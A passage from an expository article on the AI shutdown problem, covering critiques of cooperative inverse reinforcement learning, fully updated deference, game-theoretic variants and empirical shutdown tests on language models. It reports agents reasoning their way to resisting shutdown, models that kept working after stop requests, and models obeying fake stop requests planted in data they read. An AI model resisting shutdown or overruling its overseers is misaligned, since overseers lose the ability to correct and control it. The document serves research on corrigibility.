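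The negative totals are partly due to Carey's choice of numbers. If a fraction q of robots had the sign error, the human's best payoff without a working button would be 1.5 − 25.5q, which is positive when q is below about 6 per cent. The faulty robot disregards orders whatever the value of q.

Any safety method will fail if its builders make the wrong mistake, but Carey counts this against uncertainty in particular because a shutdown button exists for the occasions when every other assurance has failed. A button that works only if the prior and the reward function are free of critical errors is of little use on those occasions.

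### Checking the model

Milli and colleagues had already proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot estimates θ by maximum likelihood, picking the value that makes the human's past orders most probable. After a single order, it will agree with the human if any value of θ would make her order the best one. If it often cannot find such a value, its model is probably missing something.

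The robot therefore begins with a trial period in which it always obeys. For each order, it fits θ to that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If its choices nearly always match the orders, it starts using its own judgement after the trial. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when the model lacked features, and just as well when no features were missing.

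The check would catch the sign error if the main game were repeated. When θ is 1, the human keeps ordering the safe option, which is never best under the faulty formula, so the robot would fail the check and stay obedient. Carey needed a different error to defeat the check. Suppose the human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats both as one action, and the robot performs the worse one whenever it selects that action. Its predictions look perfect because the model doesn't distinguish the human's choice from the alternative. After the trial, the robot performs the worse action indefinitely, so if the better action was shutting down, it will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

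The check can detect only errors that make the robot's predictions fail. Carey therefore proposed relying on as little of the system as possible, in particular on a small shutdown module whose code is simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The module must be able to override the rest of the system. Even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong, the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it.

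In the indifference game, a difference of 0.01 in favour of the button was enough. The hard part is keeping the sign of that difference right under unforeseen errors. Carey did not offer a design, but thought it quite feasible to describe a system that does this within CIRL.

### Fully updated deference

Carey's robot is wrong from the start. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises another objection, about a robot that does defer at first. Once it has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them.

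Suppose an agent has three equally probable candidate utility functions, and no outcome does well on more than one of them. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button and concludes that the first must be wrong. The other two are now equally likely. Suppose pursuing the right one would achieve 10 and pursuing the wrong one would achieve 0. Picking one at random is then worth 5 on average, and we can suppose that a half-and-half mixture is too. If people left to themselves would achieve 6, the agent does best to shut down.

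But, like Rob with Alice's messages, it could also avoid the shutdown, find out which candidate is right, and then pursue that one, which is worth almost 10. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Arbital explains why the obvious repair, making the agent believe that it cannot learn the right utility function by watching people, fails. The agent defers only because it believes that people act on the right utility function, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence about which one it is. If no evidence could ever settle which one is right, the agent would act on the average of its candidates, just as if it had a fixed goal.

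Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. When people rush to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour, is told red, and goes ahead with red paperclips. The post also printed a written exchange between Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a co-author of the 2015 paper.

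Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. The example would then add nothing to the known point that an agent with a fixed goal doesn't want to be switched off. He also argued from the off-switch theorem that, unless staying on to observe is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI should propose it and let people refuse. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He added that the agent can foresee that point and defend itself in advance.

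Whether the resistance does any harm depends on what the agent ends up believing. If people's real values are among its candidates and it interprets their behaviour correctly, then the 10 it expects from staying on is what they would actually get, compared with 6 if they switch it off. The agent is not corrigible, but people are better off because it resists. If they would really be better off with a shutdown, perhaps because they value staying in control, the agent would learn that and comply. Defenders of utility uncertainty argued along these lines in 2022 and concluded that the problem was a wrong prior rather than the updating.

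If people want none of the three candidates, the agent still expects 10 from staying on, but people might get −50. Greater intelligence won't correct this, because the agent uses the same faulty rule to decide what counts as a mistake. It ends up in the same position as Carey's robot, but later. A commenter on a later forum post, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, identifies the same problem, saying that an agent can cope with irrational humans if it knows exactly how they are irrational, but not if its model of them or its prior over their values is wrong.

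The defenders are therefore right that fully updated deference does harm only in combination with misspecification, but the argument still adds to Carey's. An agent with a wrong prior may defer while several candidates remain plausible and stop once it has settled on one, so its early obedience is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Its programmers also cannot count on repairing the prior then. Arbital notes that the agent has the same incentive to protect the rule by which it learns its goal as an ordinary agent has to protect its goal.

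Much then depends on how wrong the final goal is likely to be. Russell argued that if an AI's goal were off by 0.1 per cent, so that people got at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. This is hard to dispute if the 0.1 per cent measures the value people lose, but a small mistake in writing the goal down can have a much larger effect. Carey's sign error changes only one character but turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54. Yudkowsky held that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up far from human values. He added that if someone did find the right rule, people would never need to stop the resulting AI, but it still would not let them stop it if a line of its code were missing.

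Russell thought this understated the progress. He argued that a method for learning values is an advance on writing them down, just as a correct algorithm for square roots is an advance on guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning method would be much simpler than the values themselves, but denied that it makes an agent any easier to shut down.

Arbital suggests that to share its programmers' doubts, an agent would have to treat their attempt to stop it as evidence that its own reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after accounting for that evidence. Ordinary agents instead update on what they see and then trust the result. The nearest model Arbital offers is "Death in Damascus", a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells someone that whichever city they choose will be the fatal one. It is not clear that any solution would carry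 over to shutdown.

### What CIRL was meant to do

Carey presents the off-switch result as a claim that uncertainty gives the robot an incentive towards corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors did claim such an incentive, but they left the case Carey raised, in which the robot's model contains errors, to future work.

Hadfield-Menell later described CIRL's purpose more modestly. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (Perry, 2019), he said that the project began as an attempt to formalise the problem, and that he had found this very hard to convey. He called the framework "not an accurate model of the world" and warned that its assumptions could mislead anyone who did not re-examine them. He also thought it much worse for a designer to get a robot's objective wrong than its model of physics. A robot can correct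 its physics by pushing on the world and observing what happens, but no such observation will show it that its objective is wrong.

MIRI took a similar view of the framework. In *New paper*, its announcement of Carey's paper, MIRI credited Carey with showing that CIRL can be used to formalise the problem of corrigibility. On that reading, Carey's games are a reason not to rely on the 2017 theorem for safety, but CIRL can still be used to state what a safe system would have to do.

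Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the people who build AI systems are themselves the humans in an assistance game with many players, changing rewards and much hidden information. They can convey only some of what they want, and they make mistakes doing so. A programmer who types a plus instead of a minus is a player in that larger game. Carey's robot cannot account for this mistake because it treats the formula as a fact about the human rather than as something a fallible person wrote.

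## 2022 to 2026: changed assumptions and trained systems

Carey gave the robot a wrong model of the human, so its uncertainty no longer ensured that it would defer. Later writers mostly kept the model correct and instead changed how long the game lasts, what each player can see and how reliably the human answers. After any of these changes, a robot that maximises the human's expected utility may stop deferring to her.

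### More rounds, and a price for asking

The original game ends after one round, so a robot that switches itself off gives up no later opportunities. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave (2022) let the game run for 100 rounds.

Suppose Rob can book either of two hotels for Alice on each of 100 evenings, and believes each hotel's value to her is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. Rob proposes the first hotel and Alice orders a shutdown, from which Rob learns only that the first hotel is bad. Alice cannot force a shutdown in this version. If Rob ignores the order and proposes the second hotel the next evening, she will approve with probability 0.6, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average on each of the 99 remaining evenings. Staying on is worth 0.6 × 30 × 99 = 1,782, compared with 0 for shutting down, so Rob books nothing that evening and proposes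 the second hotel the next.

Alice has only one signal for both "not this hotel" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves Rob on. A rational Alice would say "wait" if anything else were worth booking, so Rob can now infer from a shutdown order that nothing is, and it has no reason to stay on. This fix is demanding because Alice must already have judged options that Rob has not yet proposed.

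The human may well misjudge the robot's plans. Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes as plans get longer, and a robot that knows this will sometimes overrule them. Their workaround is for the robot to ask only about small, simple steps, but this requires many questions. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless, and once each question carries a penalty, the best robot skips some of them. A commenter on the post also doubted that small steps are always easy to judge, since someone approving individual bits sent over an internet connection would not know what they meant together.

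Freedman and Gleave take some comfort from how their robots fail. The robot that ignores the shutdown order pauses and asks about something else instead of booking the hotel that Alice refused. They therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and working out how much harm a nearly corrigible agent could do. The same commenter was less hopeful, because CIRL lets people correct a robot's beliefs about its goal but not the way it forms those beliefs. Carey's sign error is in the way the robot forms its beliefs, and a robot with that error does not pause.

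### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption because a powerful AI system might have far more information than the people overseeing it. In this version, the human is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the robot.

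In their File Deletion Game, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has found is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code alone is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
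|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other strategy does as well.

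Garber and colleagues also prove two limiting results. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, as in the original game. If the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. It seems to follow that telling her more should make the assistant defer more, but a variant of the game shows that it can do the opposite. The variant has three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code:

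| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if that digit is 1, because the code is then worth −0.75 on average, and agrees if it is 2. For type A code, asking her is worth 1 on average, while running it without asking is worth 2/3. The assistant does best by asking about both types, for an expected payoff of 1.

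If she can see the whole number, she refuses on 1.0, where type B would do great damage, and agrees on 1.1, where the average is 0.5. These answers suit type B, but she now blocks type A where it would help and allows it where it does harm. Asking about type A is worth only 1/3, so the assistant runs it without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Better information never lowers the payoff under the best joint strategy, but that strategy may involve less asking.

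The assistant could solve this by telling her what it knows. In the File Deletion Game, if it said "legacy" or "modern", she would choose correctly every time, and always asking would yield 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it observes can always defer. This is not guaranteed when the assistant can send only a limited set of messages. In some games, adding one more possible message makes the assistant go from always asking to hardly ever asking.

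### Answers that mislead

Neth considers a human who knows what she wants but whose answers may mislead the robot. A noisy connection might turn her "yes" into a "no", or she might lie, even to herself. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that learns a person's utilities from her past choices, and find that she has no incentive to lie to it. She can still make mistakes when two options are close in value.

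Take the case in which Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel, with a belief that is uniform between −10 and 90. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops asking if ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The limit was about 31 per cent when his range was −40 to 60. A perfectly reliable answer is worth 8 to the less confident Rob but only 0.5 to the confident one, so a few errors cancel the benefit for the confident Rob. The limit would be about one wrong answer in 10,000 if the range were −1 to 99.

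Suppose ε is 2 per cent and Alice refuses. Rob still thinks there is about a 16 per cent chance she would like the hotel. Hotels she likes are worth 45 on average and those she dislikes are worth −5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Good's theorem still holds, and Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it would book the hotel whatever she said, which shows that an agent can be willing to listen but not to defer.

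Neth accepts that a robot should overrule unreliable answers if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to write down people's values correctly, and a correct prior over those values is presumably just as hard to write. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough in the plan and slightly doubts people's answers, it goes ahead without asking.

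An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free evidence because evidence can mislead. An agent that is unsure it will update by conditionalization may also turn it down. Neth thinks advanced systems will probably have this doubt about themselves, since exact conditionalization is computationally intractable and any physical mechanism can fail.

Neth concludes with a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI systems will defer. Strong assumptions about an agent allow interesting proofs but may hold for few real agents, and weakening them to cover more agents leaves little that can be proved. Some assumptions in between might cover enough agents and still allow interesting proofs, but Neth doubts that anyone knows enough about future AI systems to say.

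### Putting deference first

A designer could also reward deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this with five reward functions, listed here in order of priority: asking before acting, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The robot maximises their weighted sum, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to ask.

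Nayebi applies this to a version of Garber and colleagues' game in which the assistant can also send messages. He proves that the best policy is always to ask, regardless of what each player knows or how often the human makes mistakes. In the File Deletion Game, such an assistant could truthfully report the type of code and then ask, which would give a payoff of 2.

The proof assumes only that the task reward has a maximum size, so a sign error in that reward, like the one Carey studied, would not stop the robot from asking. A large error in the top-priority function could. If the robot has to learn the five functions, Nayebi's limit on the probability of failure rises in proportion to the largest error in what it has learned.

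Extending the proof to many rounds is harder, because the loss from one failure to ask must outweigh everything the robot could gain later. Larger weights achieve this only if the robot values a reward in the next round less than half as much as the same reward now. Otherwise, the designer has to cap the rewards. Asking also does not ensure a good outcome, because if the human approves everything, the robot will do harm with her permission. Nayebi suggests ways to measure the five quantities in language models, but his results are theorems, and he did not train a system to test them.

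### An assistance game at scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a human and an AI assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each mistake.

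A standard reinforcement learning method produced assistants that built almost nothing, because most of their early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the rewards and the human's next actions, and used a search algorithm to plan with those predictions. With a simulated human, their assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When it built the walls too high and a player removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

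This experiment partly answers Hadfield-Menell's complaint that 2021 systems could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough. It does not test shutdown, because there is no off switch and the assistant can only wait, move, place a block or break one. It does not test Carey's objection either, because the designers gave the assistant the correct scoring rule.

### Shutdown tests on language models

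Other researchers have tested shutdown in language models, which their developers did not build to play assistance games. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive of these tests. Schlatter's team gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

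OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With an instruction to comply with shutdown in the prompt, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda used a similar test to look for the cause. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model complied 7 per cent of the time with no advance instruction and 84 per cent when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown. When the prompt also made clear how to comply and that shutdown mattered more than the maths, the model complied every time, even when told that a newer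 model would replace it. The same wording removed the behaviour in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does, though they do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

But the 2015 argument never relied on such a drive. The delivery robot locks its panel only because a shutdown would stop the delivery. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the models were reasoning in the same way, and that explicit instructions outweighed this reasoning for now. One of the investigators replied that the results showed models trying to finish a particular task and were not evidence of a general tendency to stay on. The commenter expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers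 train models on longer tasks, a prediction the experiment could not test.

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published a much larger set of tests in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave the models a way to check that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time when fixing software, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in real developers' conversations. The researchers also ran smaller tests without the check, and others with a fake stop request hidden in data that the model was reading. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

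| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model cannot tell its operator's order from a fake one. Qwen and Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests and many genuine ones. Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests, but also most of the fake ones. Neth's misleading signals pose a similar problem, since an agent that cannot trust an order has some reason to ignore it.

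Models did not always comply once that doubt was removed. In the developers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work. In all three settings, failures were rarest when the request said the team had cancelled the task. This fits DeepMind's explanation, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

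These tests cover only the first of the 2015 desiderata, shutting down on command. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score.

### Tests, theorems and missing premises

None of these rates confirms or refutes the off-switch theorem. The theorem describes the behaviour of an agent that maximises a human's expected utility, is uncertain about that utility and faces a rational human. An experiment could show that a language model is not such an agent, but the theorem would still be true of agents that are. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

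The experimenters also did not measure the quantities in the formulas, such as how uncertain a model was about the user's wishes or how reliable it took the user to be. A model might stop only because it has learned to follow instructions, or carry on because it has misunderstood them. A more relevant experiment would vary the model's uncertainty and the user's apparent error rate, and check whether deference changed as Δ predicts.

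Thorstad finds gaps in the formal arguments that agents will resist shutdown. He asks whether these arguments show that it is hard to build a competent agent that would obey a shutdown request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Thorstad accepts the proof but points out that nobody has asked this agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent might also stop when asked, because an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes would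 also violate one of Thornley's conditions, because it would not be indifferent between respecting a request and defying it. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the agent will badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them.

Thorstad also examines a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. It is then easy to construct a new situation in which most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that real systems carry over what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

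His reply to Thornley relies on the reasoning of the off-switch game, so it has the same weaknesses. An agent will treat a request as a warning only if its model of people implies that it is one. Carey's robot and Neth's Rob both aim to do what people want, but the robot dismisses a correct order as a human mistake, and Rob can hear Alice refuse and still book the hotel.

Thorstad worries that protecting against shutdown resistance can make agents less useful in practice. He cites a method by Thornley and others that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one small grid world, an agent can press a button to gain time and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while an agent trained by this method chooses at random between the long run and the short one, however many coins the long run would bring.
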